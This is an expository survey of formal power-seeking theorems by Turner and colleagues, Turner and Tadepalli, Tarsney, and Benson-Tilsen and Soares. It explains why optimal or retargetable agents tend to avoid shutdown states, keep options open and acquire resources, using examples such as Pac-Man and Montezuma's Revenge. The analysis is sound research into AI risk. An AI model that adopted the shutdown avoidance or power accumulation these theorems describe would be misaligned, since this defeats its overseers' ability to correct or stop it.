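Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of recurrent state distributions, D and D′, that are available from the same state. It has two conditions:

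- D contains a copy of D′, again by swapping pairs of states.
- The distributions in D and D′ share no states with any other non-dominated distribution available to the agent.

Then, for most distributions over reward functions, D is at least as likely as D′ to contain an optimal choice. If D has a non-dominated member outside the copy, the same claim with D and D′ swapped is false.

The first condition prevents the comparison from counting unrelated options as similar. The second prevents the swap from changing the value of a third option, which could then beat both sets. In the eight-state example, swapping End with R-down shows that the long-run options in the right room contain a copy of End. The second condition holds because only End and the right room's inner states matter to that comparison, and no option in the left room uses them.

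Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state in which the agent could stay forever. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, then for most distributions it is at least as likely to do best by ending up somewhere else as by staying in the given state. If it can reach two others, it is false that for most distributions staying is at least as likely to be best as ending up elsewhere.

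The theorem's second condition holds here because the comparison covers every long-run option. The proof needs only one pair of states. If staying in End is strictly best, swapping the rewards of End and R-up makes staying in R-up strictly best.

We can check this against the 28 reward functions that give a reward of 1 to two states. For an agent that maximises average reward, ending up in End is strictly best under 4 of them, ending up elsewhere is strictly best under 18, and the two tie under the other 6. This result is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "most reward functions favour avoiding End" than the comparison between left and right was, because it compares End with every alternative at once.

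The corollary concerns the states where an agent stays forever. It implies, for example, that standing idle in the centre of a room forever tends not to be optimal for a robot, though the robot could still cross the centre on its way to something else. When the model represents shutdown as a terminal state, a robot that enters it can never leave. A robot with other places to end up therefore tends not to enter shutdown at all. Turner and colleagues conclude that, in many such environments, policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

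### Pac-Man without its score

In the video game Pac-Man, ghosts chase the player through a maze. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of movement but remove the usual score, so a reward function can give any value to any state. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal state that shows the final configuration of the maze.

In the Pac-Man example, a ghost is on the left. Going left leads to immediate death and one fixed final screen, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run outcomes open. The corollary implies that policies that maximise average reward tend not to go left, even though most of the reward functions look nothing like Pac-Man's actual score.

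In his AXRP interview, Turner describes the swap using the example of an agent that likes dying to the ghost more than anything else. If we exchange the reward for that final screen with the reward for dying on level 53, the agent has a reason to avoid the ghost and keep playing until level 53.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked what would happen if every game ended on the same screen, which did not show the score or the maze. Turner agreed that the result could disappear. If every way of playing eventually leads to that screen, every policy has the same average reward in the long run, so dying early is no worse than dying late. Filan said he would not expect a smart agent to behave like this, and Turner accepted that an agent that cares only about the long-run average would be a bad model in that case. He suggested considering agents that discount future rewards slightly instead.

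The ghosts are equally dangerous in both versions of the game, so this exchange shows how much depends on what counts as a different state. The long-run options that make survival attractive come partly from the choice of what the final screen records.

The same structure can also make the theorem easier to apply. Suppose a robot can move freely among three similar rooms. Every way of spending its time in one room has counterparts in the other two, so its long-run options divide into three matching sets. Turner and colleagues expect many reinforcement learning environments to have such regularities, but they do not measure how many do.

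### Limits of the theorems

All these results concern optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, where the agent always knows which state it is in. In most real tasks the agent can't observe everything, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to generalise but don't prove it. Turner later extended the permutation argument to many non-optimal decision procedures.

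The requirement for exact copies is also restrictive, because irregular randomness in the environment can break the match between two sets of long-run options. Turner told AXRP that he doubts the theorems would fail completely if one probability changed by 0.0001, and he suspects a slightly weaker conclusion would still hold. The 2021 paper leaves such "almost similar" cases for future work.

The shutdown result applies only to average reward, which is the limiting case γ = 1. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They do not prove a matching result for the probability that an action is optimal. They suggest, without proof, that patient agents with γ just below 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

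Seeking POWER is also not always best for most goals. The paper gives a counterexample in which an agent can go north or north-east. When rewards are uniform and γ = 1, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, because three long-run options remain open, while going north-east leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, because only two of the same three remain. Yet going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3 and going north with probability 1/3, because going north is a detour unless the third option is the best.

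On AXRP, Turner compares this to a machine that can teleport you anywhere on Earth except one place. Spending a moment upgrading it to reach that place too would slightly increase your power, but if you want to be anywhere else, you should just go there. An action can raise POWER, which is an average over goals, by helping a minority of goals a great deal, but its probability of being optimal depends on how many goals it suits best.

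Turner and colleagues say their theorems still apply when the agent faces a fork in the road, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run options. If one set contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the larger set tends both to be optimal and to seek POWER. They think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. The north and north-east example is not a fork in this sense, because the two routes share some destinations.

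The theorems are also limited to comparing one pair at a time. Most distributions give End no more POWER than L-down, and most give L-down no more than R-down, but these need not be the same distributions. If each claim held for exactly half of an orbit, the two halves might not overlap. The ranking of End, L-down and R-down that holds for uniform rewards may therefore hold for only a small share of another orbit.

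The guarantee of at least half is also well below Yudkowsky's 90% threshold, and the 2021 paper leaves open how the majority grows when several swaps work at once. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the bound to three-quarters for avoiding the terminal state in a similar small environment.

Turner writes in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which reprints the 2021 paper as a chapter, that "the vast majority" of objectives favour plans that avoid shutdown. The 2021 theorems don't establish so large a share by themselves. Turner was more cautious on AXRP, where he said that the paper alone should not significantly change anyone's view of real-world AI risk. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines the step from the theorems to that risk in detail.

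Counting permutations also gives every member of an orbit the same weight, which a measure that favours short programs need not do. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. They say that, without further information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking where the theorems apply. But they add that we do have further information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

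They think it may still be hard to find members of an orbit that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. The swap proves that every reward function favouring the smaller set of options has a counterpart favouring the larger set, but not that a designer who wanted the first kind of function would probably write the second by mistake.

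## How large a majority the permutation argument proves, and for which agents

A single swap guarantees only that, in each orbit, at least half of the goals that favor either set of options favor the larger one. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli prove larger majorities by using several swaps. They also show that the argument applies to many agents that don't choose the best option, including some that choose the worst.

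### Using more than one swap

Suppose a game of Pac-Man has only three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game by eating a cherry or an apple. Let A be the set that contains only death, and let B be the set that contains the two fruit endings.

If a utility function ranks death highest, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry gives a function that ranks the cherry highest, and swapping those of death and the apple gives one that ranks the apple highest. Each utility function that favours death therefore yields two that favour staying alive. No function is produced twice, because the top-ranked fruit identifies the swap, and undoing that swap recovers the original. So at least twice as many permutations favour B as favour A.

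Turner and Tadepalli extend this to any B that contains n copies of A. There must be n reshuffles, each made up of swaps between pairs of outcomes. Each reshuffle has to turn A into a part of B, leave the other copies as they are, and keep the agent's full set of options the same. Then, in every orbit,

number of permutations that favour B ≥ n × number of permutations that favour A

Turner and colleagues conjectured that if one action leads to 500 times as many options as another, it is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. The 2022 paper proves this, provided the extra options are copies in the sense above.

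This ratio means that at least n/(n + 1) of the permutations that strictly favour one side favour B. That share is one half for n = 1, two-thirds for n = 2 and 90% for n = 9. The Off and On example gave the same formula as a probability under one kind of random draw, whereas here it is a minimum share that holds in every orbit, whatever numbers the original utility function contains.

The inequality does not count ties, so across the whole orbit it guarantees only that at least n/(n + 1) of the permutations either favour B or produce a tie.

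The eight-state environment shows how much ties can matter. Besides End, there are three states where the agent can stay forever, and these serve as copies of End, so n = 3. In the earlier count of 28 reward functions for an agent that maximises average reward, ending up elsewhere was better for 18 and End was better for 4, with 6 ties. Ending up elsewhere is therefore better in 82% of the cases that aren't ties and at least as good in 86% of all cases, both above the guaranteed 75%. But it is strictly better in only 64% of all cases. In the extreme case, a function that gives every state the same reward has only one permutation, which is a tie, so it satisfies the inequality for any n.

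Nine copies are enough to meet Yudkowsky's 90% threshold if we leave out ties or count them in B's favour. If we count only the goals that give the agent a positive reason to choose B, no number of copies guarantees a majority in every orbit.

### What the proof needs from the agent

The counting argument works as long as Pac-Man's choice changes in the right way when we reshuffle his utilities, a property Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. It doesn't depend on Pac-Man picking his favourite ending.

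Let θ be whatever setting directs a decision procedure. It might be a utility function, a reward function or the position of a dial. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure chooses something in A under that setting, and let φ·θ be the setting after a permutation φ. The procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if there is one permutation φ such that, for every θ,

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ)

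This is enough to show that at least as many settings in each orbit favour B as favour A. For a ratio of n to one, there must be n permutations that meet three conditions for all the settings in an orbit that favour A:

- Each permutation turns a setting that favours A into one that favours B.
- The new setting is one that the procedure allows. If designers have ruled out some reward functions in advance, a permutation may produce one of these.
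- Two different permutations never produce the same new setting, even when they start from different settings. Otherwise we would count some of the settings that favour B twice.

If k settings in an orbit favour A, each of the n permutations turns them into a set of k settings that favour B. These n sets don't overlap, so at least nk settings favour B.

The definition allows θ to be something we would not normally call a goal. In one of the paper's examples, θ is a whole number from 1 to 6. Pac-Man dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers makes him survive, so n = 5 and five-sixths of the settings favour survival. A procedure that chooses death for every θ does not meet the definition because no permutation changes its choice.

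### Best, worst, random and good enough

Suppose the three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign these numbers. The table shows the probability that Pac-Man ends up with a fruit under four decision rules. A satisficer settles for any option that meets some standard, and here it picks at random among the endings worth at least 3.

| Ghost, cherry, apple | Best ending | Worst ending | Satisficer | Random ending |
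|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

An agent that picks the best ending survives in four cases out of six, and so does one that picks the worst. The first dies when death is worth 10, and the second dies when it is worth 0.

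The satisficer is more likely to survive than to die in two of the six cases, and the other four are ties. No case favours death, so the theorem holds, but only a third of the orbit strictly favours B. Turner and Tadepalli work through the same example and write that two-thirds of the permutations strictly favour B under each of their decision rules, which their own numbers for the satisficer don't support.

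The satisficer's behaviour depends heavily on its utility threshold. At a threshold of 7, only the best ending qualifies, so it behaves like a maximiser. At 0, every ending qualifies, so it behaves like the random chooser. At 11, no ending qualifies, and the paper's definition gives both sides a probability of zero, which is another tie.

The random chooser favours fruit in all six cases because two of the three endings are fruit. It trivially meets the definition of retargetability because none of its settings favour death, so none need redirecting.

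The paper also proves the result for several rules that fall between maximising and choosing at random:

- A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(U/T), where U is the option's expected utility and T is a "temperature" that controls how random the choice is. At T = 1, it picks an ending worth 10 about 99.3% of the time, so it behaves almost like a maximiser. At T = 20, it picks the same ending only 42% of the time, and fruit is more likely than death in all six cases.
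- A best-of-k agent draws k options at random and takes the best of them.
- A quantiliser picks at random from the top fraction of its options, such as the best 10%. The proof requires every option to be equally likely before the agent discards the rest.

All these rules depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, so if the cherry and death swap utilities, they also swap their chances of being chosen. Turner and Tadepalli prove that any rule of this kind favours B by at least n to one whenever B contains n copies of A and the reshuffles leave the full set of options unchanged. This holds even for rules that aren't sensible, such as choosing the option whose expected utility is closest to 4.

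The theorem's conclusion can fail for a rule that treats some options differently for reasons other than their expected utility. Suppose Pac-Man adds 20 points to the utility of death before comparing the endings. He then dies in all six cases, because the bonus stays with death when the utilities are swapped among the endings. The theorem covers a wide range of agents, but it assumes that they have no preference for the smaller set beyond what their utility function contains.

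### Leaving the first room in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply these ideas to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is difficult for learning systems because rewards are rare. They ask whether an agent would tend to leave the first room.

The first agent chooses what will be on the screen after 1,000 steps. A reward function gives every possible screen a number, and the agent follows a policy that leads to the screen with the highest number. Some screens can appear only if the player has left the first room. The player can reach the others without leaving, or possibly by leaving and coming back.

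For this agent, the paper proves that goals favoring leaving the room outnumber goals favoring staying by at least n to one in every orbit, where n is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. Players who leave and return still count as having left, so they don't weaken the result.

Turner and Tadepalli argue informally that n is large. Leaving gives the player access to other rooms, more items and more possible scores, all of which appear on the screen. The argument is convincing, but they do not count the screens, so they give no value for n.

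No one could run this agent by brute force, because with five actions at each step there are about 10^699 possible sequences of 1,000 actions. Most of its reward functions would also look like random noise to a person, because they give unrelated numbers to almost identical screens. The paper therefore turns to systems that learn from a simpler reward, a fixed number of points for each item the player holds at the end.

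Here the result depends on how well the system explores. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never picked up the key in the first room. It would therefore receive no reward however many points each item was worth, so changing those points could not change what it learned or retarget it away from the first room.

Now suppose a better algorithm can also explore the next three rooms, and every item has a different positive value. In the first room, the player can finish with a key or with nothing. If the player leaves, they can finish with a sword, or with both a sword and a key. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if this algorithm stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two items' values would then make it leave to get the sword. This assumes that the algorithm can find a route to the sword and will take it once the sword is worth more.

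They expect Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games with rare rewards, to be even more retargetable, because it can discover more of the level and remember how to return to places it has found. They speculate from such cases that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since an algorithm is impressive partly because people can direct it to many different ends.

The paper does contain a proof for one very simple learning procedure. The system tries the game's five opening moves (up, down, left, right and jump), learns the reward for each and then chooses the one it estimates to be best. With enough trials, it will almost certainly have tried them all and behaves like a maximiser. In each orbit, at least four times as many reward functions lead it to choose another move as lead it to choose down.

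Extending the argument from games to the real world requires a stronger assumption. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that a highly capable trained agent may pursue goals represented inside it, and that different reward functions would train different goals into it. If so, changing the reward could redirect the agent towards outcomes that require power. They call this speculation and note that a trained agent does not necessarily try to maximise the reward used to train it. In 2022, they thought trained agents posed no such danger because the agents could not yet learn the complex sequences of actions involved.

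### Instrumental reasoning or the number of outcomes

An agent that chooses its least favourite ending survives as often as one that chooses its favourite. If doing badly by its own standards leads an agent to the same behaviour as doing well, perhaps the theorem has little to do with instrumental reasoning.

The worst-choice rule is weak evidence for this, because minimising a utility function is the same as maximising its negative. The minimiser plans as carefully as a maximiser does, and it avoids the ghost because Pac-Man must survive to reach the outcome it is aiming for.

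Random choice is a better test, because the random chooser has no preferences. It picks an ending at random and then follows a policy that reaches it, instead of choosing each move at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than randomly turning the steering wheel. A Pac-Man agent that moved at random would probably die early, even if almost all possible endings required it to survive.

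Instrumental reasoning explains why an agent that has settled on a fruit avoids the ghost, but the theorem doesn't establish this. It establishes only that, because of the number of outcomes, most of the permutations lead the agent to settle on a fruit. It assumes that the agent can carry out a plan to reach whatever it has chosen.

Turner and Tadepalli similarly describe their key idea as being that, under many different decision rules, an agent is more likely to choose from a larger set. They call going right power-seeking because Pac-Man can't do anything once he is dead, whereas surviving keeps both fruit endings available. The connection with power therefore comes from the environment, where Pac-Man can reach the larger set only by staying alive.

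In the opening of Montezuma's Revenge, whether the counting argument favours survival depends on what the reward is based on. Suppose the player will die unless the first move is down. If the reward depends on which move the player makes, the theorem implies that reward functions favouring the other four moves outnumber those favouring down by at least four to one, and all four moves are fatal. If the reward depends on where the player ends up, most reward functions favour going down, because a player who survives can reach more places.

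Turner and Tadepalli point out this difference. They consider an agent less worrying, though also less useful, if people can retarget its actions but not its final outcomes. Their argument about power-seeking therefore depends on agents that choose between outcomes.

In the key and sword example, by contrast, the instrumental reason doesn't depend on the number of outcomes. If both items have positive value, finishing with both is always better than finishing with the key alone. A maximiser that can get both should therefore leave the first room whichever item is worth more, so the argument doesn't need to count how many goals favour leaving. This resembles Yudkowsky's extra joule, which makes a plan better for one fixed goal. The worst-choice rule also stops giving the same result, because a minimiser wants to finish with nothing, which it can do without leaving the room.

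## Requiring the result under every measure that treats outcomes alike

The permutation theorems start from one goal and count its rearrangements. Tarsney instead builds the same symmetry into the measure over goals. He states the conditions a measure must meet to express ignorance of an agent's goals, and he calls a strategy convergent only if the claim holds under every such measure.

### Three conditions that express ignorance

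Tarsney considers utility functions that assign values between 0 and 1 to three or more final outcomes. A measure over these functions has to meet three conditions.

The measure must be symmetric, which is the exchangeability condition from the Off and On example. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals has no reason to expect the agent to prefer one outcome to another. A symmetric measure gives equal weight to all the goals in an orbit, but it can divide its weight among the orbits in any way.

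The measure must also be regular. With three outcomes, we can picture each utility function as a point in a cube, with one coordinate per outcome. Regularity means that every part of the cube with some volume, however small, has positive probability. Someone who doesn't know an agent's goals can't rule out any kind of goal in advance.

Finally, the measure must be almost surely non-uniform, meaning that it assigns probability zero to the functions that value every outcome equally. Tarsney argues that a system with such a function in effect has no goals and hardly counts as an agent. Yudkowsky's measure may still count these functions.

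These conditions don't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent, and they allow most of the utilities to lie near 0, near 1 or anywhere between. Tarsney could have assumed independent, uniform draws, as Turner and colleagues do in some of their examples, but he thinks ignorance alone doesn't justify that assumption.

### Situations as sets of lotteries

An agent in this framework faces a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in an outcome. A strategy is a policy for the whole tree and may include random choices.

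Each strategy the agent could follow gives every outcome a probability, and the list of these probabilities is called a lottery. With three outcomes, for example, a strategy might lead to the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). An expected-utility maximiser cares only about these probabilities, so we can describe any situation it might face by the set of lotteries available to it there.

With three outcomes, each lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent getting one outcome for certain. A situation is then a region of the triangle. By randomising between two strategies, the agent can reach any point on the straight line between their lotteries, so the region has no holes or dents.

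A situation is worth as much to the agent as the best lottery in its region. To predict which of two situations a random agent will choose, we need to know how often the best lottery in one region beats the best lottery in the other.

### Three grades of convergence

Suppose some ranking, such as a ranking by power, places situation S above situation T, and a random agent has to choose between them. If it finds them equally good, it picks one at random. Tarsney distinguishes three grades of convergence:

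- The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose S as T.
- It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose S.
- It is absolutely convergent if the agent chooses S with probability 1.

Each condition must hold for every pair of situations that the ranking orders, and under every measure that meets the three conditions above.

None of the grades corresponds to Yudkowsky's threshold of 90%. An absolutely convergent ranking exceeds it, but a strictly convergent one may give S a majority only slightly above half. Tarsney replies that a high threshold matters less when the stakes are high. He says a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

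### Keeping every option and gaining another

Tarsney understands power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, and he makes this precise in several ways. The simplest is inclusion, where S gives more power than T if every lottery available in T is also available in S, and S offers at least one more.

Inclusion is strictly convergent. S can't be worse than T, because S contains T's best lottery. To show that S is sometimes better, take a lottery that is in S but not in T. Because T's region is convex, we can draw a straight line with this lottery on one side and all of T on the other. Some utility function increases as we cross the line towards the extra lottery, so it values that lottery above everything in T. Slightly different utility functions also value it above everything in T. Together, these functions take up some volume, so regularity gives them a positive probability.

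Otherwise S and T are equally good, and the agent tosses a coin. So if S is strictly better with probability p, the agent chooses it with probability (1 + p)/2.

Suppose T guarantees outcome 1, while S lets the agent choose between outcomes 1 and 2. If ties between the two outcomes have probability zero, outcome 2 is better half the time, and the agent then chooses S. The rest of the time, S and T are equally good because both can give outcome 1. If the agent picks between them with equal probability in that case, it chooses S with probability 3/4 overall.

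The majority can be much smaller. Suppose there are 100 outcomes, and under the measure one of them nearly always has a utility of 1 and the other 99 have a utility of 0. Outcome 2 is the valuable one only about 1% of the time. The extra option is useless the rest of the time, so the agent's overall probability of choosing S is about 50.5%. This measure meets all three conditions as long as it gives a little probability to every other kind of goal.

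### Room to improve in every direction

The choice of measure does not matter for a more demanding notion of power, which Tarsney calls interiority. S gives more power than T in this sense if T's whole region lies inside S's region without touching its edge. An agent in S could then start from any lottery in T and move a little probability from any outcome to any other.

Suppose T gives three outcomes a probability of 1/3 each. S lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome by 0.1, which lowers the other two by 0.05 each. An agent that values only one outcome can raise its expected utility from about 0.33 to 0.43. An agent that values two outcomes equally and the third not at all can raise it from about 0.67 to 0.72. Every other agent also gains by raising the probability of its favourite outcome, unless it values all three equally.

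In general, if we take the best lottery in T and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, the result is still in S and is better than anything in T. This works for every utility function that isn't uniform, so interiority is absolutely convergent. The agent therefore chooses S with probability 1 under any measure that gives uniform functions probability zero, even one that doesn't treat outcomes alike, such as a measure over short programs.

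Yudkowsky has to assume that an extra joule improves each plan, whereas interiority guarantees an improvement for every agent with a preference.

This guarantee has strict conditions. Any lottery that gives an outcome zero probability lies on the edge of the triangle, so S can't surround it. Interiority therefore doesn't apply if the agent in T can rule out even one outcome. S must also let the agent influence the probability of every outcome, including any that seem irrelevant to its plans.

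The result also assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes. Tarsney acknowledges that an agent might dislike the act of seeking power, perhaps enough to outweigh any benefit. If so, no ranking would be absolutely convergent. He suggests that the weaker grades of convergence might still hold, because someone who does not know the agent's goals should think it as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it, but he does not prove this.

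### Copies with the outcomes exchanged

Most choices close off some options and open others. If Off leads to outcome 1 and On leads to a choice between outcomes 2 and 3, neither option's set of lotteries includes the other's. On still seems to give the agent more power, since it offers two outcomes instead of one.

Tarsney therefore considers permuted inclusion, under which S gives at least as much power as T if some rearrangement of the outcomes makes T's region fit inside S's. S gives more power if part of its region is then left over. If we swap outcomes 1 and 2, the single option after Off becomes one of the options after On, so On gives more power.

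This ranking is weakly convergent by the same kind of swap that Turner and colleagues use. A random agent is equally likely to prefer T or its rearranged copy. Since S contains that copy, the agent is at least as likely to choose S as T.

One might expect the additional lotteries to give S an advantage, as they do in the Off and On example. Tarsney shows that they may not. In his counterexample, an agent that goes up gets a single lottery, while an agent that goes down can choose between two:

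| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, option A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, option B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery for going up into option A. Going down also offers option B, so it gives more power.

Outcome 3 has the same probability in every row, so it can't affect the choice. If u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of outcomes 1 and 2, going up is better than option A by (u₁ − u₂)/6 and better than option B by (u₁ − u₂)/3. The agent therefore goes up if u₁ is higher, and goes down and picks option B if u₂ is higher. Symmetry makes these two cases equally likely, and an agent that values both outcomes equally goes up or down with equal probability. The agent therefore chooses the larger set of lotteries exactly half the time.

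Option B is useful to an agent that prefers outcome 2, but that agent would have gone down for option A anyway. In the Off and On example, some agents that would otherwise have chosen Off choose On because of the additional outcome. Counting the options isn't enough, because an option matters only if it changes some agent's choice.

Combining rearrangement with interiority restores a strict majority. This fourth notion of power, which Tarsney calls permuted interiority, requires some rearrangement of T to lie inside S without touching its edge. Suppose going down gave the agent option A and let it raise the probability of any one outcome by 0.1 while lowering the other two by 0.05 each. An agent with utilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0 would prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2, so it would go up if the only alternative were option A. Going up is worth about 0.467 to this agent, but going down and raising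 the probability of outcome 1 is worth 0.485.

Tarsney's proof relies on agents like this one. An agent is as likely to prefer T to its copy as the reverse. Every agent that prefers the copy also prefers S to T, and so do some agents that prefer T to the copy. Regularity gives this second group a positive probability, so an agent is more likely to prefer S to T than T to S.

Most agents go down, but an agent that values only outcome 1 goes up, because going up gives that outcome a probability of 0.5 and going down gives it at most 0.433. Tarsney illustrates such an exception with an agent that can choose either of two outcomes for certain. His example does not quite fit his definition, because the lotteries over only two of the four outcomes form a line, which has no interior.

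### Why no convergent ranking covers every choice

All four notions of power leave many pairs of situations unranked. A numerical score might fill these gaps. Tarsney considers one based on events, where an event is any set of outcomes. The score is the average, over all events, of the highest probability the agent can give each one.

He proves that no ranking, including the one this score gives, can compare every pair of situations, be weakly convergent, and also be strictly convergent whenever it places one situation above another.

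The proof compares two kinds of control over outcomes. With three outcomes, the agent in one situation can eliminate an outcome of its choice, which leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In the other situation, it can boost an outcome to a probability of 3/5, which leaves the others with 1/5 each.

An agent that is easy to please might value two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0. Eliminating the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while boosting gives it only 4/5. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0. Eliminating a bad outcome gives it 1/2, while boosting gives it 3/5.

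Other agents prefer to eliminate if their middle outcome is more than a third of the way from their worst to their best. If utilities are drawn independently and uniformly, the middle one is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two, so such an agent prefers to eliminate with probability 2/3. But Tarsney's conditions also allow a measure under which the middle outcome falls below that threshold for nearly all of these agents, who would then prefer to boost.

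Any complete ranking of these two situations, even one that ties them, conflicts with some permitted measure. For example, averaging over events gives about 0.69 for eliminating and 0.65 for boosting, which ranks eliminating higher, although hard-to-please agents prefer to boost.

Agents with other patterns of preference want other kinds of control. If an agent is nearly indifferent among most outcomes, it wants to influence the few that stand out. If about half its outcomes are good and half are bad, it wants to ensure it gets a good one but hardly cares which. Tarsney concludes that a notion of power derived without information about where goals come from will either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict what agents choose. Turner and colleagues' POWER can rank every state because it takes as input a particular distribution over reward functions.

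### Whether the results are trivial

Some definitions of power make it trivially useful. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who objects that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then of course it is worth having, and saying so is uninteresting. Inclusion and interiority may seem open to the same objection, since gaining options without giving anything up obviously leaves an agent no worse off.

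Tarsney accepts that his first proofs are elementary but gives two reasons why the results still matter. One is that if S is better than T for an agent, and not merely as good, the agent will take some risk to get S instead of T.

In the example where S lets the agent raise the probability of one outcome by 0.1, suppose that trying to reach S might fail and leave the agent with its worst outcome. An agent that values a single outcome would accept a failure probability of up to about 23%, and an agent that values two outcomes equally would accept up to about 7%. The other agents' limits lie between these, so every agent with any preference among the outcomes would accept a 6% risk of its worst outcome to reach S. This is more informative than saying that free options do no harm.

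His other reason is that inclusion and interiority cover several of the subgoals that Omohundro and Bostrom listed separately. Survival is one of them, if a living agent could do nothing and get the same lottery as a destroyed one.

Gathering information can also give an agent more power by inclusion. Suppose a coin is under one of two cups and the agent may lift only one. Without looking first, it has a 50% chance of finding the coin. If it can look first, it can find the coin for certain, avoid it for certain, or ignore what it saw and keep the original 50% chance. Looking first therefore adds to the lotteries available to the agent and removes none. Tarsney relates this to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximiser.

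Tarsney is more cautious about the acquisition of money, energy or computing power. Acquiring these resources increases an agent's power in the sense of interiority only if they help it pursue every possible end, an assumption he calls quite an idealisation.

He also accepts that real agents will rarely if ever face options that inclusion or interiority can rank, because most actions rule something out. He compares his results to results about infinitely repeated games, which can be informative even though no real game goes on forever. The comparison supports using inclusion as an approximation, but it doesn't show how much an agent can give up before the approximation fails.

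### When near-absolute power is within reach

Unranked options matter less to an agent that could gain almost complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. In the picture with three outcomes, absolute power is the whole triangle and every other situation is part of it. So no expected-utility maximiser prefers another situation to absolute power, though one that can already get its favourite outcome for certain may be indifferent.

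Agents that prefer to eliminate an outcome and those that prefer to boost one then no longer disagree. Absolute power includes both kinds of control, so both kinds of agent are willing to trade the control they prefer for absolute power.

Tarsney doubts that any agent could have absolute power, but nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change. Suppose an agent could give any outcome a probability of at least 99%. On a scale where its worst outcome is worth 0 and its best is worth 1, this ability is worth at least 0.99. Any agent whose alternative is worth less than that would take it if getting it required no sacrifice. There are still exceptions, such as an easy-to-please agent that can already eliminate its only bad outcome and so would not accept a 1% chance of it.

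What we can predict from instrumental convergence therefore depends partly on how much power is available. Tarsney expects most future expected-utility maximisers with a good chance of near-absolute power to find it tempting, unless their prospects are already very good or pursuing it has very serious downsides. In a world of many competing agents, such as human society today, even the most powerful individual can't get close to absolute power. Seeking power also carries risks and often means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks convergence may predict relatively little about agents in such a world.

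An agent can have absolute power without taking power from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers but would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each friend could therefore guarantee any order, so they all have absolute power at once. He expects agents that want different things and won't defer to one another to conflict over power, but he leaves a formal treatment to later work.

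### A theorem without a measure

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, also prove results that hold for individual goals, so they need no measure. They specify the world and the form of the goals in much more detail than Tarsney does. Thorstad notes that, unlike most power-seeking theorems, theirs do not build on the model that Turner and colleagues introduced in 2021.

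Their universe consists of a finite number of regions, each in one of finitely many states. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. Actions can change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. Resources can represent matter and energy, a technology, or the means to travel to another region.

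The agent knows exactly how each region will respond. Its utility function assigns a number to each possible state of each region, and its total utility is the sum of the numbers for the regions' final states. It chooses a strategy that maximizes this sum.

Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. If the state of a region, such as one where people live, has no effect on the agent's utility, then anything the agent does there can only be a means to something elsewhere.

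Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if each action returns all the resources it uses and at least one action produces something new. They give the example of solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter, because each action must return its resources within a single step. Solar panels qualify only if one step is long enough to include both making the panels and getting the energy back.

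Now suppose that the agent is indifferent to a region, and that a cheap lunch there would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that is better than anything the agent could do there without them. The main theorem states that every optimal strategy then produces resources from the region at some point. A strategy that produces none can do no better than the best plan available elsewhere without the region's resources. The cheap lunch makes a better plan possible, and the agent loses no utility from what happens in the region.

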